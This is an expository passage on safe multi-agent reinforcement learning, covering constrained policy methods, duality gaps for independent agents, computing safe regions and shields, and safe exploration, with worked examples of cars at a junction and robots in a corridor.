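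The version that Gu and colleagues ran relaxes the theory. Checking the KL divergence in every state would take too long, so the program limits its average over the states that the team visits. It also replaces the return and costs with linear approximations, and estimates all these quantities from samples. As a result, an update can produce a policy that exceeds a cost limit. The program then takes a recovery step that reduces the cost and ignores the reward. This may work well, but it happens only after the policy has violated the limit.

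Their second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses multipliers and a simpler way of keeping updates small. This comes from MAPPO, a standard learning algorithm for cooperative teams, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. For each agent's update, MAPPO-Lagrangian starts the multipliers at zero and adjusts them over a few training steps. Gu and colleagues used five, and note that this may be too few to satisfy the constraints early in training.

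They tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts are controlled by different agents. In one task, a four-legged robot had to run along a corridor, with a cost of 1 whenever it fell over or came within 1.8 metres of a wall. Both algorithms started with unsafe policies and soon reduced the cost to about zero. An unconstrained algorithm, HAPPO, was unsafe but earned at least as much reward on every task. The experiments show that both algorithms can find low-cost policies, but they don't test whether the guarantee holds during training, because the initial policies were unsafe.

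### A base action and a correction

Yang and colleagues' method, DeCOM, separates pursuing reward from pursuing safety. Each agent first uses its own observation to choose a base action, which it sends to its neighbours. It then calculates a correction from its observation, its own base action and its neighbours' base actions. Its final action is the base action plus a multiple of the correction.

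Training changes the base policies to raise the team-average return. It changes the corrections to reduce the largest violation, measured as

(max(0, C(π) − d))².

Once the cost is within the limit, this penalty is zero and no longer trains the corrections to reduce the cost further. Above the limit, the penalty's effect weakens as the cost gets closer to the limit, because the slope of a square shrinks with the number being squared. With a limit of zero, the effect at a cost of 0.01 is a hundredth of the effect at a cost of 1, other things being equal. Meanwhile, the base policies are still trained to increase reward.

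Yang and colleagues prove that the corrections approach the smallest possible violation if the base policies stay fixed and the exact costs are given. For the full method, which learns the base policies and corrections together from samples, they rely on experiments.

One experiment added three unsafe regions to the treasure game, each with its own limit. The table gives the average results.

| Method | Reward | Region 1 (limit 0.6) | Region 2 (limit 0.8) | Region 3 (limit 1.0) |
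|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.67 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Fixed price of 100 | −1.95 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 1.45 |
| Multipliers | −1.52 | 1.05 | 1.47 | 2.38 |
| DeCOM | −1.24 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| DeCOM, corrections from own observation only | −0.74 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

DeCOM met all three limits, while the multiplier method led to more unsafe behaviour than no constraint. Yang and colleagues report that the multiplier method fluctuated heavily and never settled, so its result may be due more to unstable training than to the idea of penalising harm. Sharing base actions didn't help here, probably because an agent can avoid a fixed region without knowing what the others intend. Even the best teams had costs above zero, which means they still entered the unsafe regions.

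Sharing intended actions helped more in the simulation of 500 ride-hailing vehicles, which used about a million real orders from the Chinese city of Chengdu. The vehicles had to keep the mismatch between supply and demand below 90 and the unfairness of drivers' incomes below 60. DeCOM met the first limit at 89.11 but exceeded the second by 5% at 62.99, although the paper's text describes both as satisfied. It also earned 1.8% more revenue than the unconstrained method, which did not share intended actions. In a test with cameras that track moving objects, every method exceeded the limit of 20 on operating costs. A version of DeCOM without communication had the lowest cost, 32.88, while full DeCOM had 58.90.

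### When agents act independently

Even with perfect training, multipliers can fail if the agents choose their actions independently. Chen and colleagues show this with two agents and a single state. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 point if the choices match. The team also receives a point on one safety score when both choose 0, and a point on another when both choose 1. The discount factor is 1/2, so a point at every step adds up to 2. Each discounted safety total must be at least 1/8.

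Let p and q be the probabilities that the two agents choose 0. The problem is then to maximise

2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q),

with 2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8.

The best product policies are p = q = 1/4 and p = q = 3/4. At p = q = 1/4, the return is 2/16 + 18/16 = 5/4. A central controller could do better by tossing a coin and telling both agents to choose 0 or both to choose 1. Their choices would always match, so the return would be 2 and each safety total would be 1.

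Now give the safety scores multipliers λ₁ and λ₂. For any values of these, the agents can maximise the penalised score by always choosing the same number, which gives

2 + 2 · max(λ₁, λ₂) − (λ₁ + λ₂)/8.

The dual function has a minimum of 2, reached when both multipliers are zero. The best value independent agents can achieve is 5/4, so the duality gap is 3/4.

Training with multipliers never finds the 5/4 policy. Suppose both agents start by always choosing 0. The second safety total is then zero, so λ₂ rises and both agents switch to always choosing 1. That makes the first safety total zero, so λ₁ rises, λ₂ falls back to zero, and the agents switch back. Chen and colleagues ran the algorithm and found that it alternated between these two policies. Over the rounds, both safety totals average 1, well above their lower limits, but each policy violates one of the constraints.

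The gap arises because independent agents can't mix policies freely. Each joint policy determines the discounted share of time that the team spends on each pair of state and joint action, and returns and costs are weighted sums of these shares. A central controller always has a policy whose shares are the average of two other policies' shares, but independent agents may not. For example, an even mix of "both choose 0" and "both choose 1" requires the agents' coin tosses to match, and separate tosses disagree half the time.

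The proofs of a zero gap, including that of Paternain and colleagues, apply to a single agent or to a team that may use any joint policy, but not to product policies in general. Chen and colleagues show that a gap exists exactly when every optimal joint policy requires the agents to coordinate their random choices. In that case, multiplier methods can leave violations that more training doesn't remove. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a related class of games, where they call multiplier methods "potentially unsafe".

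A ban on unsafe actions can create this gap when combined with a fairness requirement, but not by itself, because the best safe policy needn't be random. When car 2 must earn an expected return of at least 5, a central controller can still reach a team-average return of 17.5, as calculated earlier. If the cars decide independently with fixed probabilities, one of them must never go. Car 2 has to earn something, so car 1 must always wait, and the best team-average return is 10, leaving a gap of 7.5. A traffic light that switches at random would close the gap, because both cars could base their actions on the same signal.

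Chen and colleagues also propose an algorithm without multipliers. In each round, it checks the safety totals in a random order. If one falls short of its required level by more than a set tolerance, all agents update their policies to improve it. If none does, they update to improve the return. To update, each agent multiplies the probability of each action by exp(αQ), where Q is the action's estimated long-term value and α is a step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

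This avoids the duality gap but introduces another error, because each agent judges its own action separately. The error depends on the advantage gap ζ, the largest difference between the effect of a joint action and the sum of the effects each agent calculates for its own action. Suppose both cars at the junction always wait. Each car calculates that going would cause no collision, since the other car is waiting, but if both go, they collide. The individual effects add up to 0 and the joint effect is 1, so ζ = 1. The theorem divides ζ by (1 − γ)², which gives an error of about 100 at γ = 0.9. The largest possible discounted collision cost is only 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing about dangers that arise from the agents' combined actions.

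In the two-agent example, the new algorithm came close to the best product policy from starting points that Chen and colleagues selected. It satisfied the constraints after about 2,500 rounds. Chen and colleagues also constructed a second example in which the multiplier method finds the best policy in one round, while the new algorithm never satisfies the constraint from certain starting points.

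Alatur and colleagues instead have the agents solve their own constrained problems one at a time, then adopt the single change that helps the team most. They prove this leads to a Nash policy, in which no agent can improve the result alone, and provide a version with guarantees for exploration. But at the junction, the policy in which only car 2 goes is already a Nash policy under the ban, so the team could stay stuck with it.

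### How much harm remains?

Cost limits discourage exploration, a side effect that Aydeniz and colleagues try to address. In some of their games, constrained agents learned to stand still, which avoided collisions but failed the task. Their method, E2C, adds a bonus for unfamiliar observations. In the rover tests, the bonus is 1/n for an observation that an agent has had n times in the current run. This encourages agents to see new things without directly rewarding random actions.

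In tests with 6 to 10 simulated rovers, E2C reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50% compared with MAPPO, which had no safety constraint, and earned about as much reward. The limits on accumulated cost ranged from 20 to 75, which left room for many collisions. When the limit was only 2, constrained agents without E2C's bonus had slightly lower costs than E2C but performed much worse at the task. The bonus improves a trade-off between reward and harm that a ban on unsafe states and actions doesn't permit.

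Communication may help agents avoid harm caused by poor coordination. In *Co2PO*, Patel and Truong (2026) train each agent to predict whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the predicted risk is high, the agent posts a message on a shared board describing its situation, its intentions and whether it will yield. Before acting, other agents read the messages from agents in the most similar situations. The team still trains with a multiplier, and the predictor learns from costs that have already occurred.

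Patel and Truong compared Co2PO with earlier methods on four tasks in which several agents control a running robot, with a cost limit of 25. The returns and final costs below are averages over the four tasks, and the other columns give the range across tasks. The return is from the best policy whose average cost met the limit.

| Method | Return within the limit | Final cost | Highest average cost in training | Evaluation runs over the limit |
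|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 866 | 525.34 | 305–826 | 50–76% |
| MACPO | 738 | 6.94 | 0–27 | 0–1% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.54 | 3–4 | 0% |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.30 | 126–154 | 29–45% |

Co2PO earned about 7% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian but violated the cost limit far more during training. Its average cost peaked at five to six times the limit, and another summary in the paper gives a higher average peak of 231. Co2PO took between 1.6 and 2.8 million of the 3 million training steps to meet the limit, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian met it by step 16,000. Patel and Truong state that they aim for safe policies at the end of training and do not try to avoid violations during it.

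When Patel and Truong stopped training the predictor on past costs in one task, the return within the limit fell from 1,468 to 566 and the final cost rose above 25. In two harder navigation tasks, every method, including Co2PO, exceeded the limit in all evaluation runs.

These benchmarks reward methods for using a cost budget well. They average costs over agents, add them up over a run, and compare the average result with the limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian meets that standard on the running tasks, where none of its evaluation runs exceeded the limit. But its final policies still had average costs of 1.10 to 2.19 per run, and under a hard constraint any cost above zero is a violation.

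## Which states must be avoided besides the unsafe ones?

A robot driving too fast to stop before a wall hasn't crashed yet, but nothing it does will prevent the crash. A team that must never enter an unsafe state therefore also has to avoid any state that makes entering one inevitable.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) gives the example of a spaceship hovering over a planet whose gravity is stronger near the ground. The ship has five states and three actions: it can fire its thrusters at either of two levels or fall. State 5 is a crash, and every action in state 4 eventually leads to one. In state 3, only one action keeps the ship flying, and the ship can never return to states 1 and 2. The ship can keep flying indefinitely only from states 1, 2 and 3, so avoiding state 5 also requires avoiding state 4.

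The safe region is the set of states from which the agents can avoid the unsafe set U forever by some choice of joint actions. Once designers know this region, a shield can block any joint action that might lead out of it.

### Calculating the safe region

If there are finitely many states, a simple calculation finds the safe region. It starts with K₀, the set of all states not marked unsafe, and repeats one step:

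K_{i+1} is the set of states s in K_i for which some joint action a satisfies two conditions: (s, a) is not in U, and every possible next state after taking a in s is in K_i.

Each round deletes the states that have no such action. This can leave other states without one, so the next round may delete more. The calculation stops when a round deletes nothing, which must eventually happen because every earlier round deletes at least one state.

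The resulting set K is safe because each of its states has an allowed joint action that is certain to keep the team in K. A team that always picks such an action never leaves K and never takes an unsafe step.

*Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that K is also the largest such set. Let C be any set of states, none marked unsafe, in which the team can stay for ever without an unsafe step. Then C lies inside K₀. Now suppose C lies inside K_i. Every state in C has an allowed joint action whose possible next states are all in C, and so in K_i. The next round therefore deletes no state in C, so C also lies inside K_{i+1}. By induction, C lies inside the set left after every round, and so inside K.

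No policy can make a deleted state safe, not even one that acts at random or remembers the past. In a state deleted in round 1, every joint action is unsafe or might lead to a state marked unsafe. In a state deleted in round 2, every joint action is unsafe or might lead to a state that is marked or was deleted in round 1, and so on. The round number therefore indicates how soon harm can arrive. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) describes the states deleted in the first k rounds as those from which bad luck can force the system into an unsafe state within k steps.

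The calculation depends only on which next states are possible, not on how likely they are, so a next state with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a likely one.

The main difficulty is the number of states. If one robot has 1,000 states, five robots have 10^15 joint states. Sonmez and colleagues speed up the calculation for problems with a natural order, in which, for example, a safe state stays safe if the gap to the car in front grows. The program needs to store only the smallest safe gap for each combination of the other variables, and can find it by binary search. On three-dimensional grids with 10^14 cells, this took less than two minutes. But the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method remains impractical for large teams.

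### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two robots approach each other in a narrow corridor, each at a speed of 3 cells per move. Before each move, a robot can only keep its speed or cut it by 1, to a minimum of 0. The robots collide if their speeds during a move add up to more than the number of empty cells between them.

If both robots brake at every opportunity, they cover 2 + 2 cells, then 1 + 1, and then stop. A gap of 6 is therefore just enough. If only one brakes on the first move, they cover 2 + 3 cells, which leaves a gap of 1. Even if both brake on the second move, they would cover 1 + 2 cells, so they collide.

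Calculating the safe region gives the same answer. When both robots are at speed 3, the first round deletes all gaps below 4, because together they cover 4 cells on the next move even if both brake. It also deletes gaps below 2 when both are at speed 2. The second round deletes gaps of 4 and 5 at speed 3, because the robots can survive the next move by braking but end up at speed 2 with a gap of 0 or 1, which the first round deleted. The third round deletes nothing.

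It also shows which joint actions keep the robots in the safe region when both are moving at speed 3:

| Gap | Joint actions that stay in the safe region |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | None |
| 6–8 | Both brake |
| 9–11 | Both brake, or either one brakes alone |
| 12 or more | Any |

At a gap of 9, for example, one robot can keep its speed if the other brakes. The gap is then 4, and the robots, now moving at speeds of 3 and 2, need 3 + 1 = 4 cells to stop. If both keep their speed, the gap is 3 but they need 6 cells to stop.

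This calculation only applies if the robots cooperate, because it checks for one joint action that works. To find what robot 1 can guarantee alone, designers have to treat robot 2's choices like chance and look for an action for robot 1 that works whatever robot 2 does. In the corridor, no gap is large enough for such an action to exist while robot 2 is moving. With a gap of 300, for example, robot 1 can brake to a halt, but if robot 2 never brakes, it hits robot 1 on the 100th move.

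In other settings, a robot can protect itself without help. Sonmez and colleagues calculate a safe region for a car following another one, treating the leading car's braking as an opponent's move. A long enough gap is safe because the worst the leading car can do is brake as hard as possible. The following car stays safe even if the leading car's software has a fault, but this method requires larger gaps, and in a narrow corridor it would not let the robots approach each other at all.

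### An ordinary decision problem

Once the team knows its safe region K, it can remove the constraint from the problem. For each state s in K, let A_safe(s) be the joint actions that are not in U and whose possible next states are all in K. This set is never empty. The team then solves a new problem with the states in K, the joint actions in A_safe(s), and the original rewards and transition probabilities.

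Every policy in the new problem satisfies the hard constraint. Conversely, if a policy satisfies the hard constraint from a start in K, it can use only these joint actions in the states it reaches, because any other would bring a chance of an unsafe step, now or later. The best policy in the new problem is therefore also the best safe policy in the old one. If r̄(s, a) is the team's average reward, the highest return V(s) from each state satisfies the usual equation for a decision problem without constraints:

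V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of [ r̄(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

For the two cars at the junction, A_safe contains every joint action except the one in which both go. The best of these earns 2 per step, so V = 2 + 0.9V, which gives V = 20, as before.

This is simpler than giving each run a positive budget for harm, because the team doesn't have to remember how much of the budget it has used. With non-negative costs and a budget of zero, the running total is always zero. For positive budgets, McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add the running total to the state. They prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with a single state and two actions, because choosing which costs to accept under a budget resembles the knapsack problem.

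The equation also shows that the team doesn't need to act at random and can always take one best joint action in each state. The expected value of a random choice between joint actions is a weighted average of their values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) relies on the same fact for teams with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards and full observation. McMahan and Zhu show that replacing random choices in this way never breaks a constraint that holds in every run, because each action the policy might have chosen was already safe.

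Under a hard constraint, the best policy can be deterministic, and agents can carry out a deterministic joint policy independently, with each playing its own part, so the ban doesn't cause a duality gap by itself. Under an expected-cost constraint, a team may have to act at random (or follow a carefully timed schedule) to use up its limit exactly.

### Knowledge, observation and agreement

To calculate the safe region, designers have to know the unsafe set and every possible transition, but not the probabilities or the rewards. Overlooking a single transition can make the result worthless, while including one just in case can make the region empty. For example, if a robot's brakes might fail at any attempt, however rarely, they could fail every time, so no gap in the corridor is safe. If the designers can assume that at most one attempt will ever fail, a gap of 9 is enough, because in the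 worst case one robot covers 3 + 2 + 1 cells and the other 2 + 1.

Every agent must also observe the full state. A robot that misreads a gap of 8 as 9 might keep its speed while the other brakes, and one move later a crash would be unavoidable.

Finally, the agents have to agree on which joint action to take. At a gap of 9, it may be equally good for either robot to keep its speed while the other brakes. If each expects the other to brake, neither does, and they are bound to collide. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating a team as a single decision-maker gives the correct best value but doesn't determine which of several best joint actions the agents will pick when they act separately. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) calls this the coordination problem. Without a ban on unsafe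 states and actions, poor coordination reduces the team's reward, but here it can cause a crash. A fixed rule, such as "the lower-numbered robot keeps its speed", prevents this if all agents adopt it before they start.

### Improving one agent at a time

Solving the equation for V means comparing all joint actions, which is impractical for a large team. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) avoids this by improving one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed. With ten agents and five actions each, the program checks 50 actions per state instead of almost ten million.

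Li and Azizan describe safety by a function h(s), which is negative exactly when a state is unsafe. The safety value of a joint policy is

V_h(s) = the lowest value of γ_h^(t+1) · h(s_t) over all steps t ≥ 0,

where s_0 = s and γ_h is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If this is negative, the policy leads to an unsafe state at some point. For the robots in the corridor, let h be the gap, let γ_h be 0.9, and suppose both robots always brake. From a gap of 5, the gap becomes 1 and then −1, so the safety value is −0.9³, or about −0.73. From a gap of 6, it becomes 2 and then 0, and the safety value is zero.

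Discounting lets us calculate this function step by step, from V_h(s) = γ_h · min(h(s), V_h(s′)), where s′ is the next state. It also pushes distant terms towards zero. In an endless run with finitely many states, every safe state therefore has a value of exactly zero, and a state that leads to harm only after many steps has a value just below zero.

Each agent has two policies, a safety policy that ignores rewards and a task policy that pursues them. Li and Azizan call their method multi-agent dual policy iteration. It repeats these steps:

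1. The agents take turns, in random order, to change their safety policies so as to raise the team's safety value.
2. The program collects the states with a safety value of at least zero. These form the safe region found so far.
3. Outside this region, each agent's task policy copies its safety policy.
4. Inside it, the agents take turns to improve their task policies. Each one picks the action that gives the highest team return, among those that keep the team in the region given what the others are doing.

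In the last step, an agent always has at least one permitted action. The region never shrinks, so whatever the agent was doing before is still allowed.

The region this method finds may be smaller than the true safe region. Suppose the two robots are in adjacent cells and moving towards each other at speed 1. They can stop in time if both brake. But if both safety policies are to keep going, neither robot can prevent the crash by changing only its own policy. If h is 1 before a collision and −1 after it, and γ_h = 0.9, the safety value is −0.81 whether one robot brakes or neither does. The method then treats the crash as unavoidable, and the robots follow their safety policies into it. Every state in the region the method finds is safe, but the team has to start inside that region.

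This problem doesn't arise if both robots' initial safety policies are to brake. It also helps if h reflects how bad a crash is, for example if it equals minus the combined speed at impact. One robot would then brake to soften the crash, and the other would then learn that it can prevent the crash.

### Safe equilibria with low rewards

Li and Azizan prove that their method converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, which is a joint policy that satisfies the shared constraint and that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy, unless the change breaks the constraint. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, known and deterministic transitions, and exact calculations. They also explain how to extend it to random transitions by taking the lowest safety value over all possible runs.

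Such an equilibrium can be much worse than the best safe policy. At the junction, "only car 2 goes" is an equilibrium because neither car can safely raise the team average by changing its own behaviour alone. It earns a team average of 1 per step, while the best safe policy, "only car 1 goes", earns 2. If car 1 earned 4,000 points for going instead of 4, the best safe policy would earn 2,000 and the equilibrium would still earn 1, so there is no general limit on how much the team can lose.

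The outcome may depend on which agent updates first. If both cars start by waiting and car 1 updates first, it chooses to go, car 2 has to keep waiting, and the team reaches its maximum return of 20. If car 2 updates first, the team gets stuck at a return of 10. The update order is random, so each outcome occurs half the time.

*Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which the agents' actions are numbers that must add up to 1. No agent can change its number alone without breaking this rule, so every permitted policy is an equilibrium, including the worst. Bertsekas traces the problem to the constraint that ties the agents' choices together. Without such a constraint, each agent can change its action alone, but one-at-a-time improvement can still get stuck.

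Letting all agents update at the same time does not solve the problem. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which two agents each switch to what would be best if the other stayed the same, which doubles the team's cost. Two waiting cars that did this would both go and collide. The program could instead check joint changes by two agents, which would free the cars at the junction. With ten agents and five actions each, it would have to check 1,125 combinations per state, and the team could still get stuck where three agents have to change together.

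The same choice between equilibria arises in other work on shared constraints. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) guarantees that agents approach an equilibrium if they start from a permitted joint strategy and learn separately, but not that the equilibrium is a good one. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) discusses two delivery robots at a narrow corridor, where only one robot carries an urgent package. A ban on collisions doesn't determine which robot should give way. The paper's method learns to divide a shared penalty among the agents in the way that gives the highest total reward. In tests on four tasks, it raised average total reward by up to 29%. However, the penalty enforces an expected-cost limit, and the theory requires convex games. The junction game isn't convex when the cars act independently, because mixing its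 two safe policies can produce a collision.

### Tests with neural networks

For larger problems, Li and Azizan's MADAC algorithm replaces the exact calculations with neural networks. When actions are continuous, MADAC can't list the permitted ones, so it uses a multiplier to penalise actions with a negative predicted safety value. Li and Azizan state that the convergence guarantee doesn't generally hold for MADAC. The networks also have to separate safe states, whose true value is zero, from states with values slightly below zero, so small errors can misclassify a state.

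MADAC was tested on three simulated robots, each controlled by two to four agents. The robots had to run as fast as possible without falling over. The four-legged robot also had to avoid hitting the walls of a zigzag corridor, while the others had to stay within a speed limit. Across six versions of these tasks, MADAC earned much higher rewards than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with as few violations or fewer by the end of training. On the four-legged robot, it earned about as much as HASAC, which has no safety constraints and violated the limits heavily.

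But MADAC didn't keep the robots safe while they learned. On the simplest robot, it first learned to run fast, which broke the speed limit heavily, and only later to slow down. Early in training, it violated the limits more than MACPO did. Its networks had to learn where the safe region ends from the robots' own experience, including times when they left it.

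## Can a team learn without a single unsafe visit if it knows nothing in advance?

No learner can guarantee this, because it has no information about which first action is safe. Suppose an agent can go left or right. In world A, only right is safe, and in world B, only left is safe. Both worlds look identical before the agent acts, so it must go left with the same probability p in both. The risk of an unsafe action is then p in world A and 1 − p in world B. These add up to 1, so the risk is at least 50% in one of the worlds. If there are k actions and only one is safe, the risk in the worst world is at least 1 − 1/k.

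Now suppose the agent can also wait, and knows that waiting is safe. It can avoid harm for ever by waiting, but waiting looks the same in both worlds, so it never learns which way is safe. The two cars at the junction would also have to wait for ever if they knew only that it is safe for both to wait. Their return would be 0, while the best safe policy has a return of 20.

A learner can be certain of avoiding harm only if it limits itself to actions that are safe in every world consistent with its data so far. It therefore needs a safe place to start and some basis for inferring anything about untried actions from what it observes there. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration "hopeless" without a safe start, and impossible without any prior knowledge about safety.

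Delayed harm makes the problem worse. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) points out that if only actions can be unsafe, a safe action never leads to harm later. If states can be unsafe too, the learner also needs to know which states its actions lead to.

### A cautious model

The most useful prior knowledge is a list from the designers of the next states each joint action could lead to. The list may include extra states, as long as it leaves out no possible one. A team that starts in the safe region calculated from this list can be certain of staying there while it learns the rewards and transition probabilities by trial and error. Shields usually rely on this kind of knowledge.

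A list that is too long makes the team overcautious, but the team can shorten the list as it learns. Suppose the two robots in the corridor have brakes that always cut their speed by the same amount, either 1 or 2, but the designers don't know which. The designers have to plan for 1, so at speed 3 the robots need a gap of 6. The robots learn the actual amount the first time they both brake. If it is 2, each robot moves one more cell and then stops, so from then on a gap of 2 is enough.

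Heim and colleagues describe earlier work that used this approach to fly a quadcopter. The system learned a model of the aircraft and of disturbances, calculated a cautious safe region, and could usually expand that region as it collected more data. But they repeat a warning from that work that such guarantees are only as reliable as the model.

### Similar states, similar risks

If safety changes gradually from one state to the next, a robot can judge a state before visiting it. Turchetta and colleagues assume that a function r(s) measures how safe each state is, and that a state is safe if r(s) is at least a threshold h. The robot doesn't know r in advance, but it can measure it, with some noise, wherever it goes. It also knows a maximum rate of change L, so that for any two states,

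|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L · (distance between s and s′).

If r(s′) is at least l, every state within a distance of (l − h)/L of s′ is therefore safe.

The same reasoning could help the cars at the junction. Suppose r is the clearance between the cars, which must be at least 1 metre. It is 10 metres when both wait, and changing one car's action changes it by at most 5 metres. The team can safely try sending one car, because that leaves at least 5 metres, but it never tries sending both, because that might leave none. The cars can find their best safe policy without a collision.

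A robot also has to be able to reach a safe state and get back. Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats four steps:

1. It estimates r in every state with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives a margin of error, and works out which states are safe.
2. It keeps those that the robot can reach in one step from the states it already trusted, and from which it can return through safe states.
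3. From the trusted states whose measurement might reveal more safe states, it picks the one with the most uncertain estimate.
4. The robot takes the shortest safe path there and measures r.

The guarantee requires known, deterministic transitions, known limits on how irregular r and the noise can be, and a safe starting set in which the robot can travel between any two states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot then never visits an unsafe state and finds every state it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This is a chance constraint over the whole run, which is weaker than a complete ban. Setting δ to zero would make the margins of error infinite, so the robot would never leave its starting set.

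Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP with a simulated rover on height maps of Mars. The area measured 120 by 70 metres and included a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover couldn't leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version that didn't check whether the rover could get back soon got stuck, and one that didn't account for steepness attempted an unsafe slope. However, the theorem doesn't cover these runs, because they used smaller margins of error than it requires. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the statistical model to make exploration both safe and useful.

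SafeMDP assumes that r stays the same over time. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) extends the method to safety that changes. This matters in a team, where a safe route may become dangerous when another agent changes its policy.

The choice of r is another weak point. Heim and colleagues note that designers usually choose it by hand, that it only indicates what might cause failure, and that they often make it stricter than necessary. If the only signal is whether the robot has crashed, safety changes abruptly at the crash, and nearby measurements can't be used to predict it.

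### The last moment before danger

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, ask how little data is enough for complete safety. Their system moves in continuous time:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes, f(x) is the system's own drift, and g(x)u is the effect of the action u. The designers know nothing about the drift except that it changes gradually with the state. They know which way each action pushes the state and have upper and lower bounds on how hard it pushes. They also know a barrier function φ(x), which is negative in unsafe states.

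Ray and colleagues first prove that the current state alone is not enough to guarantee safety, even if g is fully known. As in the two-worlds argument, if the system is at the edge of the safe set, then for any action the agent chooses, some possible drift would push the system outside it.

But a record of the last moment, however short, is enough for an agent to correct its course without knowing the drift f. Just before the present, the state was changing at a rate of f(x) + g(x)u_last, where u_last is the previous action. The drift can't jump, so switching to a new action u changes this rate by g(x)(u − u_last). For example, suppose a robot approaches a wall at 3 metres per second, and each extra unit of thrust adds between 1 and 2 metres per second away from it. Four extra units add at least 4 metres per second, so the robot moves away at 1 metre per second or more.

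Their algorithm lets the learner act freely while φ is above a chosen margin, and overrides its actions otherwise. If φ starts at or above the margin, it never falls below that margin. If it starts below, it rises at a guaranteed minimum rate until it reaches the margin. Both guarantees hold with certainty.

This requires actions that can immediately push the state in any direction. A car's brakes change its speed immediately but its position only later, so a car whose state consists of position and speed doesn't meet this requirement. The proof also assumes that there is no noise, that the correcting action can be as strong as necessary, and that the algorithm can react at every instant. In a model with separate time steps, a single step could take the system from safe to unsafe before the algorithm reacts. Ray and colleagues leave noise and separate time steps to future work.

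In a simple one-dimensional simulation, the method was safe from the start, while five other adaptive methods needed more data before they were safe. Ray and colleagues also combined the method with REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, in a simulated vehicle-steering task. The vehicle never became unsafe during training, and it learned about as fast as with REINFORCE alone, which caused safety violations.

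### A safe policy with room to spare

Designers may already have a policy that is safe but earns little reward, such as a cautious rule-based program for a self-driving car. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy to explore. It studies a single learner with several goals, such as speed and low energy use, and proves that with high probability the learner has "zero constraint violation" throughout learning.

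However, they define a violation as the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds its limit. Their "stepwise" version still limits expected cost, but at a particular step. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes at that step in 1% of runs has zero violation.

The algorithm needs a policy whose expected cost γ is strictly below the limit τ, and it needs to know γ. Before each run, it proposes a new policy and calculates an upper bound U on its cost. If U is above τ, it runs the known safe policy instead with probability

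(U − τ)/(U − γ).

This keeps the average cost at or below τ. For example, with γ = 0.02, τ = 0.1 and U = 0.5, the algorithm uses the safe policy in five out of six runs. In the sixth, it runs a policy whose expected cost may be five times the limit. The average over this random choice is 0.1, which meets the limit.

The difference between τ and γ makes the exploration possible. If it is ten times smaller, the team needs 10,000 times as many runs for the same accuracy, according to the leading term of Li and colleagues' formula. A ban on unsafe states and actions reduces the difference to zero, which leaves no margin for exploration. The known policy then shows only that its own actions, such as waiting at the junction, are safe.

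If the designers know a safe policy but not its cost, the algorithm first runs it repeatedly to estimate γ. If they don't know a safe policy, Li and colleagues no longer promise zero violation, only that total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts.

### A finite number of accidents

A learner that can't avoid all accidents can still try to have only finitely many. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that has no model of its environment and receives a damage signal of 1 after an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. They regard unsafe events during training as unavoidable, but want a final policy that never causes damage.

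If there is only one state, the learner tries actions at random and discards each one the first time it causes damage. Safe actions never cause damage, so the learner keeps them all. Each unsafe action causes exactly one accident, such as a single collision between the cars at the junction. An action that causes damage with probability μ is discarded after 1/μ tries on average.

With several states, the learner keeps a table of all pairs of state and action, and at first presumes that all of them are safe. It marks a pair as unsafe if it causes damage, or if it leads to a state where every action is already marked. This gradually uncovers the safe region from experience. If the learner can test any unmarked pair at will, the expected number of tests until it has marked every unsafe pair is at most

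(L + 1) · (|S||A|/ρ) · log(|S||A| + 1).

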